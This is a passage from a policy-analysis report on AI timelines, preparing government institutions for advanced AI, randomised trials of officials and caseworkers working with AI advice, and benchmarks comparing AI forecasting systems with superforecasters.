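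There also seems to be an arithmetic error. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, which would make the 2035 future 1.75 times as valuable as the 2045 one instead of 1.93 times, but wouldn't change the ranking. Forethought says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. The main lesson it draws is conceptual, that people who compare timelines should ask what success would be worth as well as how much risk they could remove.

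### When the important decisions happen

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive keep changing. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. By August, AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines slightly. Assuming that nobody slows AI down, one of its forecasters gave a 60% chance of this milestone by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that it comes later or not at all.

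People will make important decisions about AI for years before and after advanced AI arrives, so even a known arrival date would not be a deadline. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reportedly endorsed a rough estimate that 15% of the importance of these decisions falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This is later than his forecasts of AI itself, which imply roughly an even chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031.

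Suppose a ministry can either have a decision-support tool ready at the start of 2029 or carry out a deeper reform that takes effect at the start of 2033. The tool would be ready in time for decisions that account for 85% of the total importance (25 + 20 + 40), and the reform for decisions that account for 60%. To be worth as much as the tool, the reform would have to improve each decision about 1.4 times as much.

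This assumes that the tool keeps working. If it becomes obsolete at the end of 2032, it helps only with decisions that carry 25% of the total importance, and the reform is worth more even if it improves each decision only half as much. Governments replace software much more often than constitutions, so durability could easily matter more than a four-year head start. A tool that works with each new generation of models would have both the head start and the durability.

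The results also change if effort achieves more in some periods than in others. Suppose it counts for three times as much before 2029, when few people are working on the problem, and a third as much after 2036, when many are. The four periods then carry about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the weight. The tool is in time for 56% of the weight and the reform for 32%, but both miss the period before 2029, which has the most. A modest improvement to existing procedures in 2027 could be worth more than either. These weights are guesses, like the percentages they adjust, and the comparison depends heavily on whether early effort is that much more effective.

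### Is institutional reform too slow?

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, asked whether there is a safe course between developing AI too fast and leaving it to someone less cautious. A reader commenting on the essay suggested building better institutions, for example with prediction markets and new voting systems, but worried that these might take decades to grow from small experiments to shaping national decisions. Another commenter, apparently Karnofsky, welcomed such work but gave two reasons for not concentrating on it. He thought the mismatch with AI timelines was a big problem, and he found it very hard to identify reforms that would improve all decision-making, because the long-run effects of a reform such as a new voting system are difficult to predict as circumstances change.

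The objection about speed is convincing for new voting systems if AI comes early. Institutions would have to change after AI can greatly improve their competence but before it becomes extremely dangerous. If that period is shorter than about three years, large reforms probably can't be finished in time, even with AI's help. But many changes are smaller. A department could approve a secure AI system for its staff, or decide in advance who has authority in an emergency. The objection is also weaker if AI comes late, or if much of what matters happens after 2036, as Greenblatt's figures suggest. In those cases, large reforms could still be finished in time to be useful, and because they take years, there is reason to start soon.

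The objection about unpredictable effects is harder to answer. A rule that speeds up a ministry in 2028 might help a worse government act quickly in 2035. Trials and expiry dates limit the damage, but a reform that works in a quiet city council may fail in a national emergency. The reply's narrower approach is to identify the measures that would most reduce the biggest risks, and then look for institutional changes that would help the world evaluate and adopt them. If one such measure is a halt to dangerous training runs, for example, the next step is to check who has the authority to order it, what evidence they would need and how soon they could get it.

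This approach covers only the decisions that people foresee. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours general improvements to decision-making partly because they might also help with problems nobody has imagined yet. Each view seems to suit a different timeline. If AI research becomes automated within two or three years, the main decisions and the companies and officials who will make them are already fairly clear, so it makes sense to prepare for those decisions. If it takes twenty years, today's list of decisions will probably be badly out of date, and it makes more sense to improve general competence, provided that people can identify which reforms do that.

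### What can wait for better AI

A more radical objection is that nobody needs to prepare institutions at all. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, it will take over and no reform will matter. If it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can. On this view, people should work on alignment and leave everything else until later.

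*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some work can be left to later AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand is useful in the meantime but achieves little after that. It also argues that preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that shapes human preferences, has limited value because both will probably come late. Institutions can leave a problem to later AI if the problem comes later, nothing done today would rule out a solution, and the people in charge will be able and willing to use its help.

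Those conditions often fail. Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. For instance, AI may disrupt public debate before it is good enough to help govern that disruption. A group of people could also use moderately capable AI to take over a country. The paper predicts that this danger will arise earlier than takeover by AI alone, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have power than to gain power from nothing. Once such a group controls the more advanced systems, nobody else can use them to restore the balance of power.

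The opportunity to deal with other problems comes before the problems arrive. International norms on autonomous weapons are forming now and may influence how many drones countries build later. The paper expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the previous significant agreement lasted almost 60 years with little change. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn, and elected leaders and chief executives usually stay in office for years. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could begin and end within one presidential term. In that case, voters' last chance to choose who governs it would be the election before it starts.

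An agreement to share power may also be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence and the US has an 80% chance. Both might prefer a binding deal that guarantees China 20% of the resources and the US 80%, since most people would take a certain share over a gamble with the same average. If each side values a share at its square root, the deal is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, to China, while racing has an expected value of 0.20. For the US, the deal is worth √0.8, or about 0.89, while racing has an expected value of 0.80. After the race, the winner has everything, worth 1, and would lose by sharing.

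The calculation works only if both sides dislike gambling with power. A government that wants to impose its ideology on the whole world may value controlling a fifth of it only one fifth as much as controlling all of it, or even less. Each side also has to believe that the other will keep its promise after winning, which the paper concedes is very difficult to arrange. AI-assisted verification might help, which is one reason to want such tools before the race ends.

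Early work can also determine whether officials can use advanced AI. Civil servants in sensitive jobs often cannot use the best models because of procurement rules or confidentiality concerns. The paper recommends changing those rules, agreeing confidentiality terms with suppliers and training staff in advance. These steps could give officials AI help during the critical months if advanced AI comes early. If it comes late, they still give officials years to learn when AI advice is wrong, and make it less likely that a government that is far behind will adopt everything at once in a crisis.

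Institutions can have good reason to prepare now even if they are not confident that advanced AI will arrive early. The paper compares preparation to home insurance, which a homeowner can no longer buy once there is smoke in the house. If the intelligence explosion never happens, cheap preparations will have been a small loss. The comparison fits staff training or a trigger, which is a commitment made in advance to act if a stated condition is met, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. It fits a permanent new agency less well, because the agency would cost money every year and might do harm before advanced AI arrives.

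### Getting useful tools before the dangers

If some problems arrive before the AI that could help with them, one solution is to develop that AI sooner. In its essay on AI tools, Forethought argues that people can change the order in which applications appear even if they cannot change the overall pace of AI. It doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. The gain might be only weeks or months for commercially popular applications, but it could be many months or even years for neglected ones.

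Developing a safety tool a few months sooner can matter if the tool then arrives before the systems it is meant to address. Suppose that software for verifying AI treaties will be ready in month 20 and that the systems it should monitor will exist in month 18. If the software is ready three months early, governments can agree on monitoring before any of them has such a system to hide. If the systems appear in month 12 instead, the same speed-up shortens the unprotected period from eight months to five. Nobody knows in advance which will come first. If the systems are equally likely to appear at any point in a 24-month period that includes the three months gained, the chance that the speed-up changes the order is 3 in 24, or 12.5%. If the period is only eight months, the chance rises to 37.5%, though gaining three months may then be harder.

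The order of invention is only part of this, because a tool does not help until an institution uses it. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers had proven the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but covid vaccines did not arrive until late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Forethought therefore suggests better user interfaces, stronger privacy protection and a brand that officials trust, as well as technical work such as collecting records of past mistakes to train decision-support systems on. Much of this work can begin without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires competitors to agree.

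One objection is that companies will build the tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, concede that market forces may leave few good opportunities, that a charitable project may displace a commercial one, and that AI may later make the same work trivially cheap. They reply that a market can take a year or two to react, which may be long enough to matter, and that some tools have few paying customers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of forecasting, where traders will pay for predictions about markets but much less money is available for forecasts on many other questions.

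This reply applies best to work that stays useful when the models change and that companies have little reason to do, which is a much narrower programme than "build AI for better decisions". Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete, and they expect good datasets to last longer than improvements designed for one model. A records system that lets a regulator test each new model on the regulator's past cases would probably qualify, but another chatbot that summarises documents would not.

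The other objection is that such work could speed up AI and leave less time to prepare. It could attract investment, and a system built for forecasting might also become better at planning. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that tools like automated negotiation are peripheral to AI progress. Publicity about these tools may attract money, but work on them may also draw talented people away from more central research, so they think the net effect is probably very small. Where the effect is larger, as with automating research, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the lost preparation.

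80,000 Hours adds that any effect on hype would be tiny compared with the billions of dollars that companies already spend on AI. That is true, but a small project's contribution to good government may also be tiny, so the two effects need to be weighed against each other. If a month of general preparation is worth the same as a month of earlier access to the tool, a project that brings the tool forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by one day is clearly worthwhile. A project that brings both forward by six months gains nothing. Fact-checking tools are probably closer to the first case than strategic planning tools are.

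The objection also assumes that faster AI progress is always bad for institutions, which some people who worry about AI dispute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an earlier start might make the fastest period slower, because researchers would already have found some of the software improvements that would otherwise be found during it. Institutions would have less time to prepare for that period but more time to react once it began. This would be risky for a ministry that has not begun to prepare, and the paper doesn't estimate how much slower the fastest period would be.

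### Which measures pay off when

If AI research is likely to become automated by about 2028, the best measures use people and technology that already exist. Institutions can write detailed plans around current safety techniques, bring in experienced specialists and settle who decides what in an emergency. Some of this would also help if AI takes longer. Forethought notes that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can then move on to other problems.

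Some measures make sense mainly if advanced AI arrives late. Forethought's examples include outreach to school and university students, support for candidates in junior political offices who may later hold senior ones, and the growth of AI safety work in China. New voting systems and deep civil service reforms are also in this group. These measures would do little if advanced AI arrived in 2027, but they would probably have to begin before 2034 to help with an arrival in 2035.

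Several cheaper measures should be useful on either timeline. Staff can learn to use AI and to check its work, departments can record the reasons for their decisions, and governments can agree in advance to act when AI reaches certain capabilities instead of on a set date. Agreements to limit or share power are also worth pursuing either way, but countries have to make them while the likely winner is still unclear.

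## Experiments with officials and managers advised by AI

Training staff to use AI and check its work is worthwhile only if staff make better decisions with AI than without it. The best way to find out is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without the tool. Few such trials have involved officials, and one of the most informative took place in an unemployment insurance office.

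### Colorado's unemployment office

When someone in Colorado quits a job and claims unemployment benefit, an official called an adjudicator decides whether they are eligible. If the claimant and the former employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely Stanford-based team's trial of a tool that drafts these questions.

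For the tool, the team trained two copies of Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the office's past cases. One suggested topics, and the other turned the adjudicator's chosen topics into questions that the adjudicator could edit or delete. The agencies required all claims data to stay on Colorado's secure system, which ruled out more powerful models hosted elsewhere.

Eight adjudicators drafted questions for ten past claims a week, with the tool one week and without it the next. Whether they started with the tool was random. They produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send.

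All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. Those drafts were slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

Without a control group, the office might have concluded that the tool worked. The reviewers also compared the tool's unedited drafts with the questions the office had sent when it first handled the claims. They preferred the tool's draft in 54% of 90 comparisons and the historical one in 31%. This evidence is fairly weak because the sample is small, but a vendor could easily present it as proof of improvement. However, the reviewers also preferred the drafts that adjudicators in the trial wrote without the tool to the historical ones,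 by 56% to 26%, so the office's past work was easy to beat without any AI.

Magesh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The adjudicators may have been better than average, since managers helped select them. They had no backlog, and the trial software put the relevant facts on one screen. People also tend to take more care when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). These factors make the trial's drafts look better than the historical ones, but they don't distort the comparison with the control group, because the same adjudicators worked under the same conditions with and without the tool.

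The comparison with the control group measures only what the tool adds for fairly experienced people with time to think. In a recession, an office may have a huge backlog and many new recruits. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to help in those conditions. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would have to randomly assign the tool to staff handling live claims during a backlog.

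The tool may also have made the adjudicators' work more consistent. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they might have missed. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' unaided drafts below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Greater consistency would matter to claimants, whose benefits shouldn't depend on which official handles their case. But the result rests on two people, and the researchers identified them by asking who had found the tool helpful, so another office could not use it to predict which of its staff would benefit.

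### Documents and data at a central bank

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose a documents task or a data task and first took a short test without AI. The researchers then randomly chose who would do the main task with an application running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

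In the documents task, participants answered questions about an insurance company's report on its finances and governance. Two graders marked each answer from 0 to 4. The AI group averaged 2.21 and the control group 1.89, a 17% improvement, and the AI group reported taking 33 minutes, compared with 50 for the control group. In the data task, participants answered questions about a large insurance dataset, and the control group used a spreadsheet. The AI group did 12% worse, scoring 32.3 out of 40 compared with 36.5, and was no faster.

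Part of the 17% improvement may come from the marking scheme. Participants could reasonably answer some questions with a plain yes or no, but such answers earned at most one mark out of four. On two of these questions, 35% and 25% of the control group answered this way, compared with under 5% of the AI group, whose application tended to write longer answers. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and first-test scores also reduces the improvement to about 12%.

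The data result has a different weakness, which is that staff with data skills tended to choose the data task. Of the 67 people in it, 49 had full marks on the first test, so the AI could do little to improve their work but could still introduce many mistakes. It might have helped colleagues who rarely use spreadsheets. About a quarter of participants dropped out of each task, which could have affected either result.

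Even within the documents task, the benefit depended on the question. The AI group did well when one section of the report contained the answer, and worse when a good answer required information from throughout the report. Deciding whether an insurer is in trouble is probably more like the second kind of question. Staff who had scored in the lower half on the first test gained most.

An earlier experiment with management consultants had similarly mixed results. As Fitzpatrick and colleagues summarise it, consultants with AI came up with new product ideas faster and did so more than 40% better, but they did worse on a business problem that required them to combine figures with customer interviews. McGlauflin (2023) reports that a 30-minute training session on ChatGPT made people do even worse on the business problem because it left them overconfident. A ministry that offers a short course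 on prompts could have the same problem, so it should test whether trained staff get better at rejecting bad answers.

Managers may also ask a chatbot for forecasts. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models expect recent trends in share prices to continue, although individual stock returns tend to reverse. The models are also too optimistic and give ranges that are too narrow. The paper's 2024 version cites surveys in which executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return, but only 36% of the ranges did. GPT-4's ranges were much better calibrated. An executive who adopted the model's range might become less overconfident but more inclined to chase trends. The paper can't show whether this would happen, because the executives never consulted the model.

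### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, controlled how often the AI's advice was right, whereas most trials test one system at whatever accuracy it has. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles, who help clients apply for benefits but don't decide the claims. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance so that between 0 and 21 of the 45 were wrong.

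Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. Scores were 57% with a chatbot that was right 53–73% of the time, 73% with one that was right 80–93% of the time, and 76% with one that was right at least 96% of the time. The chatbot's suggestions barely changed how long caseworkers took.

Caseworkers' accuracy levelled off partly because they could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

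Wrong suggestions also led people away from answers they would probably have got right. The table covers the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows how accurate a chatbot would need to be for caseworkers to do as well with it as without it.

| Difficulty | Correct without a suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
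|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

A chatbot that was right 60% of the time at every level of difficulty would help staff with hard questions but make them noticeably less accurate on easy ones. The first row is based on only four questions, so its figures are rough. Real chatbots may also be more accurate on easy questions, which would reduce the harm. Even so, an office could use a mediocre chatbot more safely by limiting it to questions that staff usually get wrong. Gosciak and colleagues suggest basing the limit on consequences instead, so caseworkers might avoid the chatbot for questions such as eligibility.

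The conditions were close to ideal, because nobody had to work out what to ask the chatbot. The real chatbot that inspired the trial, built by the company Nava, correctly answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% of a smaller set of open-ended questions.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40%, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* repeats the figure. Both describe the same 125-person trial as Gosciak and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm its result. The 40% appears to be a relative improvement, since a rise of about 20 percentage points from 49% is a relative increase of roughly 40%. The same project also included a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14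 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. If the chatbot is as helpful as the trial suggests, caseworkers in the pilot missed much of the benefit.

### Using AI against bias

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, tested whether a chatbot could help people avoid bad choices when they already have all the facts. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One group had no AI, a second could click to consult the model, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth also had to send a message, but the model encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

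The version that people had to consult, and that gave direct answers, had the largest effects on three of the four biases:

- **Sunk costs.** Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a meeting, after which a library offered a better room for free. Without AI, people who had already paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than people who had paid $30. With AI, the difference was 16 points.
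- **Outcome bias.** Participants imagined being a taxi driver who chose the route with the lower risk of delay. Without AI, they were 32 points more likely to choose the worse route next time if their passenger had missed a flight. With AI, the difference was 10 points.
- **Anchoring.** Participants saw either 100 or 50,000, described as a random number, before estimating how many babies are born in the US each day. The two groups' median estimates differed by 24,000 without AI and by 2,000 with it.

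The result on outcome bias matters to institutions because an inquiry can make the same mistake as the taxi driver and punish officials for bad luck. The anchoring result is less relevant to policy because the answer, about 9,900, is a fact that a chatbot may have memorised. A finance ministry estimating the cost of a new programme has no such fact to look up, and the same number might anchor both the chatbot and the staff.

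The AI made the fourth bias, the decoy effect, worse. A decoy is an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive, such as a print-only magazine subscription that costs the same as print and online together. Contrary to earlier research, the decoy had no effect on people without AI, but it affected those who had to consult the chatbot. BIT examined the chatbot's advice and found that it could identify the decoy, explain that it pushes people towards the expensive subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the logical choice. A minister could get the same kind of advice when choosing between three options if one was included to make another look good.

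The benefits did not last when participants no longer had the AI. BIT asked them to solve new problems involving sunk costs and decoys without the chatbot, and those who had used it earlier did no better than those who had not. An agency that wanted less biased decisions would probably have to consult the AI each time or train its staff in some other way.

One problem with the experiment is that many people assigned to use AI dropped out. The completion rate was 94% without AI, 70% with the direct version and 65% with the reflective one. People willing to wait for a chatbot may also be more careful in general. Dropouts probably do not explain the whole sunk-cost result, because that would require a difference of about 59 points between high and low costs among the 30% who left the direct version, twice the difference in the control group. A bigger limitation is that participants had nothing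 at stake. A minister who cancels a half-built railway has to admit publicly that the money is gone, and advice to ignore sunk costs doesn't make that easier.

### When a team beats its better member

A team of a person and an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Measured by Hedges' *g* (roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), the teams did 0.64 better than people alone, a fairly large effect, and 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

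On the measures studied, people advised by AI did worse on average than the AI alone, but better than people alone. The comparison with the AI alone matters when an institution could legally let the AI decide. In many benefit offices and courts, an official must make the decision, so the relevant comparison is with people alone.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI and asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. On such decisions, teams of people and AI fell short of their better member by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the teams outperformed their better member by 0.19, but there were few such results and this gain could be due to chance.

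Later evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023, possibly because newer AI was a better partner. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is an update that uses AI agents to find studies, extract their results and keep the analysis current. Its studies are more recent, mostly involve generative AI and barely overlap with the earlier set, yet it again found that teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Mistakes by the AI agents in selecting studies or extracting results could affect these averages.

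In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams beat both humans and AI working alone by 0.46 when the humans were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

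One can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. Let *h* be the person's accuracy and *a* the AI's, and assume that their errors are independent. Both are right with probability *ha*, and exactly one is right with probability *h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*). If the team picks the right answer in a share *s* of those split cases, its accuracy is

*ha* + *s*[*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)].

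For the hotel reviews, *s* is about 60%. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of the split cases, so people's own judgement made things worse. In the bird task, *s* is about 86%, while people who always trusted themselves would have been right in 61% of the split cases. If the person and the AI make the same errors, as advisers with similar sources often do, there are fewer split cases and the team has less to gain from choosing well.

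Greater human skill does not guarantee a gain, however. In Colorado, adjudicators using the tool did only as well as adjudicators working alone. A gain would have been expected, because the task involved writing and reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the tool's unedited ones. The adjudicators were not simply accepting what the tool wrote, since they used its draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and their edits improved the drafts. The tool may have had little to add that experienced people would not have thought of.

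Helping people know when to defer to an AI is difficult. Many designers show the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers exact quotations from the rules, which they can check. This seems promising for legal questions, which have rules to quote, but checking would take time, and they have yet to show that it improves accuracy.

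People also might not add much on unfamiliar cases, where institutions most want their help. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study that gave teams of people and AI cases unlike those in the AI's training data, across three tasks. The teams did no better than the AI alone.

The order in which the person and the AI judge could matter too. Officials who see the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to accept it. If they record their own answer first, they form an independent view, and the institution can later check how often the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one. But this takes longer, and people may defend an answer once they have written it down. Colorado's adjudicators and the caseworkers in Los Angeles could see AI suggestions before committing themselves, and neither trial compared this with recording an answer first.

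A trial at the University of Stavanger in Norway tested whether good AI advice makes leaders more willing to accept bad advice later. People with leadership experience answered three business problems, according to the trial's entry in an economists' register, AEA RCT Registry's *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026). One group got helpful AI advice on the first two problems after giving an initial answer to each, and the other got none. Both groups then faced a project that had already cost $90 million and probably wouldn't succeed, and the AI misleadingly advised them to spend another $10 million because of what they had already spent. The trial finished with 102 eligible leaders, about half the planned number, and the entry lists no results or paper.

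Another option is to divide the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is better at. Just three of the 106 experiments tested this. Their average result was 0.22, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### From one person's answer to an institution's decision

In all these trials, individuals worked on tasks that usually took minutes, and at most about an hour. Nobody had to persuade a colleague, negotiate with another department or defend the result in public. Magesh and colleagues measured the quality of adjudicators' questions but have not yet established whether better questions lead to fewer wrong decisions or appeals. The trials also can't show whether colleagues and superiors would catch an official's mistake or pass it on.

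The participants also had much less power than the people whose decisions matter most during the transition to advanced AI. Caseworkers and adjudicators apply existing rules to one case at a time, and experts can usually agree on a right answer. A minister deciding whether to restrict a new AI model has few comparable cases and may never learn whether the decision was right. This makes it harder to learn when to trust AI advice and to measure whether it helped.

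The AI systems in these experiments are all now old. The Colorado experiment used a small model, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with far more capable ones. A current system might do well on the Irish data task, for example. The findings on how people respond to advice may stay relevant for longer, especially those from Los Angeles, where the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves. Raising it from 80–93% to at least 96% improved the caseworkers' score by only three points. Better models will therefore help less than expected if staff still cannot tell when to follow them. Staff might learn to trust a reliable system after using it every day for a year, but that cannot be tested with 45 questions and no feedback.

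Better models could also make it harder to justify keeping a person involved. In the 2024 analysis, when the AI outperformed the person, teams beat unaided people by 0.74, more than in the average study, but did much worse than the AI alone. Offices may then be tempted to remove the person. Accuracy on past cases is not enough to decide this, because people also take responsibility, hear appeals and may notice when the rules themselves produce unjust results.

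*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a planned trial in Sri Lanka that should come closer to ordinary policy work. The trial will involve 60 mid-level and senior officials who draft or review policy documents. Half will get an AI platform that searches government documents and evaluations of past programmes, and shows the sources for its answers. They are due to use it from September 2026 to September 2027, so there are no results yet.

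With 30 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect only effects of 0.73 standard deviations or more. The average benefit of AI over people alone in the 2024 analysis was 0.64, so the trial could easily miss a benefit of typical size. It mainly measures the officials' attitudes to evidence and AI, and how they say they use evidence. The researchers will also check whether the policy documents use more research, but not whether the policies turn out better.

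## Tests of forecasting, scenario and source-checking tools

Forecasting tools are much easier to test than tools for policy work, because a forecast about next month can be scored when the month ends. AI systems now compete with people in contests that involve hundreds of such forecasts at a time. These contests measure accuracy well but provide little evidence on whether a good forecast helps a minister make a better decision.

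### How an AI forecasting system works

Most of these systems are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, shows one at work. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and the blogger asked a system from the company FutureSearch about its chances. A typical system goes through these steps:

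1. It makes the question precise enough for someone to check the answer later. Here the blogger did this himself, by asking whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040.
2. It breaks the question up and searches for evidence. Within two minutes, FutureSearch's system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. It treated success as a chain in which a treatment has to work, reach the market in time and win over enough users. If the chances of these were 40%, 50% and 35% (invented figures, each assuming the earlier steps succeed), the chance of all three would be 7%. The system's actual answer, after five minutes, was also 7%.
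3. It looks for a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For colds, the record was 50 years of failed attempts at a vaccine.
4. It produces several estimates, by running one model repeatedly or by using models from different companies, and combines them, often by taking the median.
5. It calibrates the result against its own record. If events that it called 80% likely happened less often than that, its developer can pull later forecasts towards 50%. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), multiplies this by one number and adds another, both chosen to fit past results, and converts back. Multiplying by 0.7 and adding nothing turns 80% into about 72%.

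*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, gives some idea of how much each step matters. Calibration improved bots' Brier scores (explained below) by 0.016 on yes/no questions. Of the prizewinners in an autumn 2025 tournament, 86% combined several forecasts. Among the top 15, 40% said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. The last two figures come from a survey, so they may partly show that good developers do more of everything.

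### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

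Everyone gets lower (better) Brier scores on easy questions, so a fair comparison needs the same questions or an adjustment for difficulty. ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, adjusts for difficulty and converts the result to a "Brier Index". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 on this index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

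Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of humans on the same questions using the formula 100 × ln(*b* / *h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie, and if the bots gave the outcome 60% and the humans 70%, the bots score −15.4.

### AI against expert forecasters

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half from datasets such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems are compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the overall accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi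 AI. On the market questions alone, it scored 76.6 on the Brier Index in August, above the superforecasters' 75.6.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old and limited. The 39 superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually make superforecasters more accurate. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute that ran the comparison also acknowledges that it becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

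Another problem is that ForecastBench shows participants the market's price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this doesn't make the contest unfair to them, but it matters to a ministry because most of its questions have no market. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is little better than coin-flipping. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Those models had no access to news, so a full system would lose less without a price.

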